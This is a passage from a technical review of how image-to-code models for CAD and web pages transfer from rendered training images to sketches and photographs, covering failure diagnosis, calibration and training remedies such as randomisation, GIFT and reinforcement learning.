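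| Parameters | Commonest value (%) | Trained model (%) | Estimated share read from the image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 16.77 → 3.14 | 57.71 → 50.27 | 49 → 49 |
| Arcs | 31.31 → 22.93 | 51.44 → 50.61 | 29 → 36 |
| Circles | 26.13 → 6.41 | 72.23 → 57.81 | 62 → 55 |
| Extrusion distances | 14.78 → 14.78 | 34.38 → 33.07 | 23 → 21 |

For lines, the model's accuracy fell by 7 points while the estimated share stayed the same, so those points had apparently come from the old format. For circles, the estimated share also fell, perhaps because the new numbers are harder to predict.

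Guessing of this kind can hide a failure to read the image. Suppose a model reads 60 per cent of circle parameters from renderings but only 20 per cent from photographs, and guesses the rest. The share it reads has fallen by two-thirds, but its accuracy in the old format would fall from 70 to 41 per cent, a drop of only about two-fifths. In the revised format, its accuracy would fall from 63 to 25 per cent, a drop of three-fifths. A model that read nothing from the image would still score 26 per cent in the old format, which could be mistaken for partial success.

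The invalid rate may not reveal the problem either, because a program made of common values is likely to produce a shape. RealCAD's problem with photographs was visible because many of its programs were invalid. The rule also underestimates what a blind model can do, because the model can use the numbers it has already written. For example, after one corner at 128, the next is quite likely to be at 223.

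### Outputs that look too typical

Models still drift towards ordinary designs on web pages, even though web pages have no single list of common numbers. Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Pattern over Pixels*, tested this with 30 of Si and colleagues' real pages, each with a row of similar elements such as cards or menu items. The researchers changed the width or font size of one element to 80, 90, 110 or 120 per cent of the normal value. They then hid the new value in the HTML and asked five leading models, two of them specialised for coding, to fill it in from the screenshot.

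| Element changed | Correct value (%) | Same value as its neighbours (%) | Other wrong value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card width | 21.17 | 69.78 | 9.06 |
| Font size | 7.89 | 80.22 | 11.89 |

The models gave the neighbours' value more often when the difference was harder to see. They did so 50.7 per cent of the time when a card was 80 per cent of the normal width, and 82.2 per cent of the time when it was 110 per cent. Codex-5.3 was by far the best on cards, with 68.61 per cent correct, but got only 13.89 per cent correct on font sizes.

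Nguyen and colleagues also sorted 237 wrong answers that came with an explanation. In 59.1 per cent, the explanation described the changed element as matching its neighbours. In 26.2 per cent, it relied only on the HTML. In 14.8 per cent, it identified the difference but then rejected it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, calculated that a card was about 118 per cent as wide as the others, but concluded that 100 per cent "seems most consistent with the pattern". The first group seem to be reading failures and the last group structural failures, though a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

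In this test, the models tended to follow the pattern on the page, which is not quite the same as following patterns from the training set. The HTML also included the neighbours' values, which made copying easy. Someone who uploads only a screenshot gives the model no such text.

Calò and De Russis (2026), in *WebUI-95*, used UI2Code^N, a fine-tuned model, to recreate real web pages and analysed 10,000 of the results. The copies scored higher than the originals on an automatic measure of visual quality, averaging 0.518 against 0.487, and their scores varied less. The copies were also slightly more alike, with the average distance between two pages' image features falling from 0.150 to 0.137. The pages that came out worst often had overlapping layouts, embedded media or custom fonts.

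Calò and De Russis credit the higher quality to the model turning broken or half-loaded pages into complete ones. This helps them build a clean dataset, but it also means the model replaced what was in the picture with something more conventional. The effect is small, and they did not compare the copies with UI2Code^N's training pages, so a shift towards those pages in particular is still an inference. A developer could test for it by checking whether the outputs for very different sketches resemble each other, and the training pages, more than they resemble the sketches. A similar tendency might explain why fine-tuned Pixtral did worse than its base model on another platform's screenshots.

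### High confidence in wrong answers

These errors would matter less if the model's output showed where it was uncertain. But *Secret MCP* (2026) points out that a code generator has to choose a value even when the picture doesn't supply one, whereas a written specification can mark it as unknown. Fine-tuning only on complete programs also gives the model no examples of declining to answer.

Some general models fail in ways that are easy to catch. In *Exploring In-Context Learning for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2026), a model sometimes explained at length why an image was hard to transcribe, and sometimes repeated part of a line endlessly.

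Confidence scores are less helpful. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked two small VLMs to identify food in 100 photographs, with four options for each. He then degraded the photographs in six ways. For severely darkened images, the results for Qwen2-VL-2B were:

| Measure | Change from the original photographs |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99 → 0.22 |
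| Confidence the model stated | Down by 0.029 |
| Average probability of the tokens in its answer | Down by 0.057 |

The model was guessing, yet both kinds of confidence hardly changed. On milder degradations, token probability seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones well, but this is weak evidence because Qwen made so few mistakes there (one in a hundred on the original photographs). Larger models can be overconfident too, even on ordinary questions about images. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average confidence of 0.999 on one benchmark while answering 55.6 per cent of the questions correctly.

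Average confidence is especially uninformative for code. According to *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), it was typically above 0.90 on two standard benchmarks, whether programs passed or failed their tests. Syntax makes most tokens in a program easy to predict, which raises the average. If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to 580 of the 600 tokens in a CAD program but only 0.5 to the 20 that set the dimensions, the average is still 0.97. The probabilities of those 20 tokens would be a better warning.

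Fine-tuning has no consistent effect on how well a model's confidence tracks the quality of its output. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 216 combinations of model, task and measure on text tasks. After fine-tuning, confidence tracked quality less well in 112 of them and better in 104. Confidence could also change with closeness to the training data even when quality did not.

However, fine-tuning does not always make a model overconfident. *M-PFT* (2026) tuned CLIP's prompts with a method designed to keep confidence accurate. Over four unfamiliar test sets, one of them black-and-white sketches, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 2 percentage points, compared with almost 4 for untuned CLIP. Ordinary prompt tuning, though, can make CLIP overconfident on novel inputs, according to *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026). The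 CLIP results may also not apply to image-to-code models, because picking one category from a list is much simpler than writing a program. None of these studies measured the confidence of a fine-tuned image-to-code model on sketches or photographs. That confidence probably stays too high, but nobody has shown by how much.

### Finding the fault

A developer can find the fault by changing the input and running the model again, since neither the output nor the model's confidence reliably reveals it.

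| Test | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Blank the image | The score barely falls | The model was relying on typical values and getting little from the picture |
| | The score collapses | The model was using the picture, even if it made mistakes |
| Replace handwriting with typed text | The output improves | Handwriting was causing trouble |
| | No change | The fault lies in the drawing, the structure or the code |
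| Redraw the sketch with clean lines in the same places | The output improves | Uneven or faint strokes were causing trouble |
| | No change | The layout is too unusual, information is missing, or the model can't write the code |
| Change one visual factor at a time | One change repairs the output | That factor is a main cause |
| | No single change helps | Several factors act together, or the fault is not visual |
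| Describe the correct result fully in words, without a picture | The output is correct | The model can write the code, so the fault is in reading or structure |
| | The output is still wrong | The model can't write the code, or needs a different prompt |

A test of how a model answers without visual information should use a completely blank image. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA answered 94 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly with the full images, and 78 or 88 per cent with part of each image blacked out, depending on how much was missing. Without any image, it answered "no" every time and scored 50 per cent. Some VLMs can't run without an image, so *HumanVQA* (2026) gave those a plain grey one.

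A blank-image score also needs to be compared with what guessing can achieve. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, three models that could not see the object answered "3" to every question about how many of its floors were visible, and were right 43 per cent of the time. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that 2,190 of 4,751 questions were answered correctly by at least one of five models with no image, though five attempts at each question, some of them multiple-choice, will produce many lucky guesses. For code, the outputs are worth comparing as well as the scores. If the page generated from a blank image closely resembles the page generated from the user's sketch, the sketch probably contributed little.

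A model that does better with typed text than with handwriting did not necessarily misread the handwriting. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed VLMs the same questions in different fonts. Changing the font could move accuracy by as much as 38 points, and a handwriting font lowered it most. Yet two of the models got only 0.9 to 6.1 per cent of the words wrong when transcribing that font, and they were not noticeably more likely to answer a question wrongly when they had misread more of its words.

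Asking for a transcription first can help show whether a model misread an input or went wrong after reading it. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 30.71 per cent of a set of maths problems shown as images in an ordinary font. When it transcribed each image first and worked from the transcription, it solved 94.77 per cent, about the same as with the original text (93.56), so it could read the problems. Sun, Yuan and colleagues found that most of the models wrote much shorter answers to images than to text and skipped the working. With a labelled sketch, a developer could ask the model to list the labels and dimensions, check the list, and then supply it along with the sketch. If the list is right and the code is still wrong, the fault comes after reading.

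*VISTA-Bench* (2026) varied font size and font style separately, and found that very small text and a brush-like style caused the most trouble for most models. For a photograph of a part, the factors to vary one at a time would include colour, background, shadows and camera angle. It helps to test each factor in both directions, by removing it from the failed photograph and adding it to a clean rendering. If adding a shadow to the rendering breaks the output, shadows are a problem for the model. If removing the shadow from the photograph doesn't fix the output, the photograph has another problem as well.

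A model's attempts at the same picture can vary a lot, so one run per image is not enough. On rendered parts, the newer CAD-Coder that Giannone and colleagues tested averaged an IoU of 0.698 with one attempt and 0.807 with the best of ten. If the output seems to improve after a single change to the input, that could easily be luck, so each version needs several runs, preferably on a few dozen different images.

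## Training changes that improve transfer

Freezing weights, penalising drift and averaging weights can protect the base model's existing abilities, but they can't train it to match a shadow or a wobbly pencil line to the right code. To do that, developers can change the training pictures, train on the results of running the code, or add a correction step when the model is in use. Researchers have tested many of these remedies only on inputs that resemble the training images.

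### Randomising the appearance

Domain randomisation varies the lighting, textures, backgrounds and object poses in rendered training pictures so widely that real pictures should fall within the range, instead of trying to reproduce one real setting accurately. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews the method for models that locate objects in images.

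Let $R(c, a)$ be the picture that a renderer makes from the program $c$ with appearance settings $a$. Training then minimises the average of the usual loss over random settings:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta\left(x_i \mid R(c,a), X_q, x_{<i}\right)\right]$$

The correct tokens $x_i$ stay the same while $a$ changes, so any cue that depends on $a$ becomes unreliable. In GenCAD-Code, a surface's shade of grey indicates its angle. If the lighting direction changed from picture to picture, the same shade could correspond to many angles, and the model would have to rely more on the edges.

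A developer can safely randomise only the properties that don't change the correct code. For a CAD part, these include colour, lighting and background, but the code for a web page has to reproduce the page's colours. Mirroring, which is common with photographs, would put a page's menu on the opposite side from where the code places it.

In several of the studies that Hofmeijer and colleagues review, making rendered training images more varied helped more than making them more realistic. Adding a few real images to the training set also often improved results a lot. They suggest that the real images stop a model from relying on artefacts of the renderer. These gains were on real photographs, but the task was finding objects, which is much simpler than writing a program. They also warn that no amount of variation guarantees that the next real input will fall within the range covered by the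 training images.

Randomisation needs extra rendering but no extra labelling. There is little direct evidence on whether it helps image-to-code models. Giannone and colleagues found that standard image augmentation raised CAD-Coder's IoU only from 0.698 to 0.710, but they tested it on renderings like the training images. Those renderings contain none of the changes that augmentation prepares a model for, so the test couldn't show much benefit.

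### How software imitates a pencil sketch

The designers of HiCAD, Zhang and colleagues, turned each training part into a sketch as follows:

1. Run the CadQuery program, scale the solid to a standard size and approximate its surface with triangles.
2. Work out which edges are visible from a fixed viewpoint and which ones the part itself hides.
3. Convert each edge into a list of points.
4. Find the outer limits of all the points, including the hidden ones, and fit the visible edges onto a canvas of 512 by 512 pixels.
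5. Subdivide each visible line so that it has more points.
6. Shift the points by small random amounts, called jitter.
7. Join the points with strokes on the blank canvas.

Jittering each point independently makes a line wobble but barely moves it. If $n$ points move by a typical distance $d$, the line's average position is off by only about $d/\sqrt{n}$. With 16 points and a jitter of 4 pixels, that is 1 pixel. A model can learn to average out the wobble and recover the exact drawing. But a person may draw a whole edge 20 pixels too low, and averaging along that edge won't reveal the mistake. This could be one reason HiCAD lost so much accuracy on human sketches. Shifting whole strokes, tilting the view and leaving gaps would imitate people better.

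Li and colleagues built a similar tool for web pages. It replaces every image in the HTML with a placeholder that will become a crossed box. It then renders the page, converts it to greyscale and runs an edge detector, which keeps only the lines where brightness changes sharply. Next, text-recognition software finds the blocks of text, and the tool covers them with wavy lines. Each wave is a chain of smooth curves, and the tool shifts their control points at random to make the line look hand-drawn. The size of the text block determines the length of the waves and the thickness of the stroke.

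Li and colleagues tested three general models on 50 of these sketches. The models tended to score slightly higher on visual similarity than with human sketches, but sometimes lower on layout. The researchers attribute this to the software leaving out fewer details than people, who often skip small elements when sketching a long, complicated page and concentrate on the main layout.

Deleting random elements from the software's sketches would make them more realistic, but the developer would also have to decide whether to delete those elements from the code the model is trained to produce. If the code kept a button that the sketch lacked, the model would learn to invent buttons, which a user with a rough idea might prefer. If the developer deleted the button from both, the model would learn to follow the sketch closely, which might suit a user with a careful drawing better.

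Both tools take few resources to run because they need only existing programs or pages, but their benefit is harder to establish. Li and colleagues offered their tool for training but didn't fine-tune a model on its sketches. HiCAD and the systems trained on Hand2CAD's software-made drawings work to some extent on human drawings, but neither project compared them with the same model trained on shaded renderings, so it is unclear how much the imitation sketches helped.

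### Turning renderings into photograph-like pictures

To prepare RealCAD for photographs, Sun and colleagues used an image generator to give renderings a more realistic appearance. The generator includes ControlNet, an add-on that makes it follow a line drawing as well as a text prompt:

$$x_{\text{new}} = G\left(x_{\text{rendering}},\, e,\, p;\, \epsilon\right)$$

Here $e$ is a map of the rendering's edges, $p$ is the text prompt and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The original CAD program has to remain the correct answer for the new picture, so the edge map is included because it tends to keep the outlines in place while the material, texture, lighting and shadows change. Without it, the generator might round a corner or fill in a hole, and the model would then be trained on a picture that doesn't match its program.

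Sun and colleagues also added a contrastive term to the loss, which makes the features of two pictures similar if they show the same part and different if they don't. For pictures $i$ and $j$ with feature vectors $\hat z_i$ and $\hat z_j$ of length 1, the similarity and the loss are

$$s_{ij} = \alpha\, \hat z_i^\top \hat z_j + b, \qquad \ell_{ij} = -\log \operatorname{expit}\left(y_{ij}\, s_{ij}\right)$$

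where $y_{ij}$ is 1 for the same part and −1 for different parts, and training also sets $\alpha$ and $b$. A rendering and a photograph of one bracket count as the same part, as do two views of it.

They trained four versions of the system to measure each change separately. Each cell gives the result on renderings first and photographs second.

| Version | Command accuracy (%) | Parameter accuracy (%) |
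|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 75.98 → 60.18 | 62.21 → 49.98 |
| Contrastive term only | 75.98 → 61.65 | 62.15 → 48.98 |
| Altered renderings only | 72.51 → 62.61 | 60.90 → 51.48 |
| Both | 72.94 → 64.85 | 61.35 → 52.03 |

With both changes, the transfer gap in command accuracy shrinks from 15.8 to 8.1 points. Only 4.7 points of that reduction come from higher accuracy on photographs, and the other 3.0 come from lower accuracy on renderings.

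The gain on photographs is also close to the margin of error. If scores on the 117 test objects have a standard deviation of 25 points, and two versions' scores on the same object correlate at 0.5, the margin of error for the difference between their average scores is about 4.5 points. The smaller gains from each change alone could easily be due to chance.

This is still one of the few remedies that researchers have tested on photographs with and without the change. The data split also set aside photographs of 275 other printed parts for training, so the experiment doesn't show how well altered renderings would work without real photographs. The results don't include the invalid rate or shape error for each version. The complete system failed to build a part from almost half of the photographs. The method also requires running an image generator on the training pictures and printing parts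 to photograph.

### Thirteen hundred coloured shapes

Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, tested whether models could learn a skill from extremely simple pictures and apply it to photographs. The task was to say which of nine regions of an image contains a named object. Each training picture showed a single shape on a black background, such as a red plus sign, and every combination of shape, size and position appeared equally often. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,296 of these pictures and tested them on 8,548 questions about photographs from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes.

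For comparison, they trained on COCO, once with 1,296 balanced examples and once with all 161,086. The table shows accuracy on the COCO test photographs.

| Model | Before (%) | Simple shapes (%) | Balanced photographs (%) | All photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30 | 43 | 67 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 45 | 65 | 64 | 26 |
| Molmo 7B | 37 | 58 | 45 | 6 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 39 | 60 | 61 | 20 |
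| CLIP | 22 | 22 | 36 | 36 |

Training on pictures of shapes, which look nothing like photographs, raised the scores of the four models that write text by 13 to 21 points on photographs and 33 to 58 points on held-out pictures of shapes. Gain retained (the gain on photographs divided by the gain on shapes) was about 0.6 for LLaVA-OneVision, Molmo and Qwen2-VL and 0.2 for LLaVA-NeXT, although the two test sets don't match. About 130 training pictures were enough for most of the improvement on photographs.

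Rizzoli and colleagues emphasise that training on the shapes beat training on the full COCO set. This is a weak comparison, because training on the full set went badly wrong. LLaVA-NeXT produced empty answers, and Molmo often gave answers that weren't among the options. The researchers had used the same training settings for 124 times as many examples. The balanced photographs are a fairer comparison. Training on them gave an average of 59 per cent across the four models, about the same as the 57 per cent from training on the shapes.

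Adding three extra shapes to the training pictures raised LLaVA-NeXT's score on photographs from 42 to 54 per cent but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's from 65 to 60. The extra shapes may help only models that have trouble picking out the named object.

The experiment shows transfer to photographs at almost no cost, but on a very small task. Before fine-tuning, the models had strong biases, such as answering "top" or "bottom" for objects halfway up the picture. Fine-tuning may mostly have corrected how they used nine labels they already knew, whereas learning to write CadQuery requires much more. For CAD, the most useful lesson may be to balance the training set, since GenCAD-Code consists mostly of short, simple programs.

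### Learning from the model's own attempts

The usual training loss penalises a correct part if its program differs from the reference. GIFT, the method of Giannone and colleagues, addresses this by running the model's own programs and checking the parts they build. The fine-tuned CAD-Coder writes between 8 and 128 programs for a training picture, and CAD software calculates each part's IoU with the correct one. The result determines what GIFT adds to the training set:

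| IoU of the attempt | New training example |
|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | None, because the part is practically identical to the original |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | The original picture with the attempted program |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | A rendering of the attempted part with the correct program |
| Below 0.5 | None |

An attempt that scores between 0.9 and 0.99 gives the model another acceptable way to build the part, but with a small error in its shape. The model's own attempts add only programs that it already writes, so if CAD-Coder always draws a rectangle as four lines, it is unlikely to learn the rectangle command from them.

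In the examples made from worse attempts, the program doesn't match the image. If the correct plate has four holes and the attempt has three, GIFT shows the model the three-hole plate and trains it to write the program for the four-hole one. Giannone and colleagues see this as practice in recovering the right part from an imperfect image. It may also teach the model to prefer parts from the training set to what the image shows. That would help with test parts from the same collection but could hurt with unusual ones, so better results on familiar parts wouldn't show which effect was responsible.

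On familiar renderings, with a single attempt, adding only the alternative programs raised IoU from 0.698 to 0.742. Adding only the examples from worse attempts raised it to 0.761, and adding both raised it to 0.782. The gain shrinks to 0.012 when the best of ten attempts is counted (0.807 for the original model and 0.819 for GIFT), so GIFT mainly makes the model's good answers more frequent. One attempt from GIFT scores about as well as the best of five from the original model, which helps users who have no correct part to compare against and so can't tell which of five attempts is best.

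These gains are all on familiar inputs. GIFT also scored higher on photographs, but only in the preliminary test described earlier. The method expands the training set from 163,000 to about 370,000 examples, and the developer has to generate and build all the attempts first. GIFT also needs the correct part for every picture, so it can't learn from photographs of objects that nobody has modelled.

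### Rewarding the part that the program builds

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several programs for an input, software scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The developer needs a way to score the result but doesn't need a reference program.

Kolodiazhnyi, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *cadrille*, used this to move from software-generated parts to parts that people had designed. Their model, Cadrille, accepts images, text or point clouds (sets of points on an object's surface). They first fine-tuned it on a large set of generated CadQuery programs. Adding human-designed parts to this stage didn't help and could even lower the scores. Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues blame inconsistent code, because the human designs use commands that the generated programs never contain. Reinforcement learning avoids the conflict by comparing only shapes. The score for a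 program $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} 10 \times \text{IoU} & \text{if the program builds a part} \\ -10 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

The model then compares each score $r_g$ with the average for the same input. The difference, called the advantage, is

$$A_g = r_g - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i$$

where $G$ is the number of programs. Suppose three of four programs build parts with IoUs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the fourth fails. Their scores are 9, 6, 3 and −10, with an average of 2, so the advantages are 7, 4, 1 and −12. Training raises the probability of the first three programs and lowers that of the fourth. The failed program has the largest advantage in absolute terms, so this score puts strong pressure on the model to write programs that run.

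CC3D, a collection of scanned objects, is the most realistic test in the paper. CAD-Recode, an earlier model that took point clouds as input and was trained only on generated parts, reached an IoU of about 0.60 on CC3D, and nearly a tenth of its programs failed. Picking the best of ten attempts raised its IoU to 0.74 but took ten times as long. After reinforcement learning, Cadrille achieved the best results published at the time on CC3D and three other datasets, with only one attempt per input. With images as input, its invalid rate fell from 7.7 to 0.1 per cent.

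This is better evidence of transfer than a gain on generated parts, but it mostly shows transfer to unfamiliar content. Cadrille's images are renderings of 3D shapes, so they contain no camera effects, clutter or real lighting. The near-zero invalid rate may not hold everywhere. Giannone and colleagues list Cadrille's average IoU for images and point clouds as 0.920 excluding failed outputs and 0.827 including them, which implies that about a tenth of its outputs failed.

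HiCAD's reinforcement learning used a similar score, with 80 per cent of the weight on IoU and 20 per cent on whether the right faces touch each other. On software-made sketches, this stage raised IoU from 0.669 to 0.691 and cut the invalid rate from 1.20 to 0.22 per cent. Zhang and colleagues do not report results on human sketches for a version without this stage, so the gain is known only for inputs like those in training.

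Their test of Cadrille on human sketches also gives reason for caution, since most of its programs failed. They started from Cadrille's weights after reinforcement learning and continued training on software-made sketches. The reinforcement learning evidently didn't prevent these failures, although the later training may have undone some of its benefit. Results on web pages are more encouraging, since UI2Code^N improved on complex real pages after reinforcement learning that included real pages.

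Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing time because the CAD software has to run during training, usually on CPUs while the more expensive GPUs sit idle. Zhang and colleagues generated ten programs per input and used only 20,000 examples for each kind of input to reduce that time. The method also needs a target shape, which a photograph alone doesn't provide.

### Does supervised fine-tuning memorise?

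Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that models trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses fixed answers, tend to memorise their training data, while models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) learn rules that also work beyond that data.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In a card game, the model sees four cards and must combine their values into an equation that equals 24. In a navigation task, it follows written directions through a city using street-level images. After training, they first changed the rules. For example, jacks, queens and kings had all counted as 10, and now counted as 11, 12 and 13.

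| Task with the new rules | Starting model (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card games solved | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation steps correct | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Chu and colleagues then changed the images, testing a model trained on black cards with red ones and a model trained on New York routes in other cities. Reinforcement learning again improved results on the unfamiliar inputs, while supervised fine-tuning did poorly. The reinforcement-learning model also scored 77.8 per cent on a navigation benchmark, where the previous best was 44.0 per cent. In the card game, they found that reinforcement learning had made the model better at recognising the cards, even though the reward depended only on the final answer.

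The red cards are a true appearance shift, since the colour doesn't affect the solution, but the shift is tiny compared with that from a rendering to a pencil sketch. The new cities change the content as well as the appearance. The reinforcement-learning setup let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker, and more rounds of checking led to better generalisation. Part of reinforcement learning's advantage may therefore come from the revisions. Supervised fine-tuning was still needed first, because it taught the model to answer in a stable format.

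*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks to the training data to explain why reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, and proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to close the gap. It also cites earlier work in which fairly small models reasoned better after supervised training on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can filter training data by itself. If all the attempts at an input get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that input. This happens when an input is so easy that every attempt is perfect, or so hard that every attempt fails. Supervised fine-tuning trains on these inputs too. Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues filtered further by using only inputs on which three attempts had an average score below 7.5.

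If filtering explains most of the advantage, a developer could get much of the benefit from a method like GIFT, which selects examples before training and doesn't run CAD software during it. But Zhu and colleagues' point that reinforcement learning changes a model's outputs less suggests that filtering isn't the whole explanation. A direct test would train one image-to-code model both ways on the same renderings and compare the results on human sketches or photographs.

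### Redrawing the input in the training style

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and make the user's picture look more like the model's training pictures. In diffusion-driven adaptation, which Hofmeijer and colleagues describe, an image generator trained on pictures in the familiar style redraws each new input in that style before the model processes it.

The redrawn pictures may still differ from the originals in ways that affect the model. A later method, synthetic-domain alignment, therefore also fine-tunes the model on generated images, so that training and test pictures come from the same kind of generator. According to the review, this improves robustness to unfamiliar inputs, but the reported result is for recognition models, not models that write code.

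Chen and colleagues' depth and normal maps are the closest equivalent for CAD, and they helped CADCrafter on photographs. The model also had to train on such maps, so a user can't add this method to an existing model.

Redrawing takes an extra run of a large image model for every input, and it can change the content. A generator that makes a pencil sketch look like a finished web page might usefully straighten a crooked box, but it might also turn an unusual menu into an ordinary one. An edge constraint like RealCAD's would help with a photograph, but with a sketch it would also preserve the wobbly lines that the redrawing should remove.

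### Rendering the output and correcting it

The last option is to run the generated code, compare the result with the input and fix the differences. Zhang, Liu and Li (2025), in *See it. Say it. Sorted*, built a system of this kind that turns hand-drawn flowcharts into editable vector graphics without any fine-tuning:

1. A VLM describes the sketch, and a language model writes a first version of the code.
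2. Software renders the code. The VLM compares the picture with the sketch and names one to three differences.
3. A language model writes several corrected versions, some cautious and some bold.
4. The VLM picks the best picture. If no new version is better than the current one, the system keeps the current one and looks for other changes.

The limit of three changes keeps the drawing from alternating between flawed versions, which could happen with a long list of good and bad suggestions. The VLM also describes differences as relative changes, such as making a box half as wide as the canvas, because VLMs do this more reliably than they estimate coordinates.

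Comparing results by eye on ten sketches, the researchers found that the system reproduced the layouts more faithfully than images generated directly by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually within three rounds. Those models generated images rather than code, so the comparison doesn't show how much the corrections improved the system's first version. With five candidates, each round takes seven model calls.

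Li and colleagues measured how much feedback improved the web pages that models generated from human sketches. A simulated user compared each generated page with the original and suggested changes. Within five rounds, the best models gained up to 7.1 points in visual similarity and 2.7 in layout similarity. But the simulated user could also see the original page's code, so its feedback also supplied information that the sketch lacked. Testing one page took between 40,000 and 160,000 input tokens.

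For fine-tuned models, the best evidence on real inputs again comes from UI2Code^N, which did better on real pages when it could revise its code.

Correction works best when the picture and the rendered output are easy to compare, as two screenshots are. A photograph and a grey rendering of the same bracket differ in many ways that don't matter, so the model has to pick out the difference that is an actual error. A model that misread a faint pencil line the first time may also misread it when checking its work.
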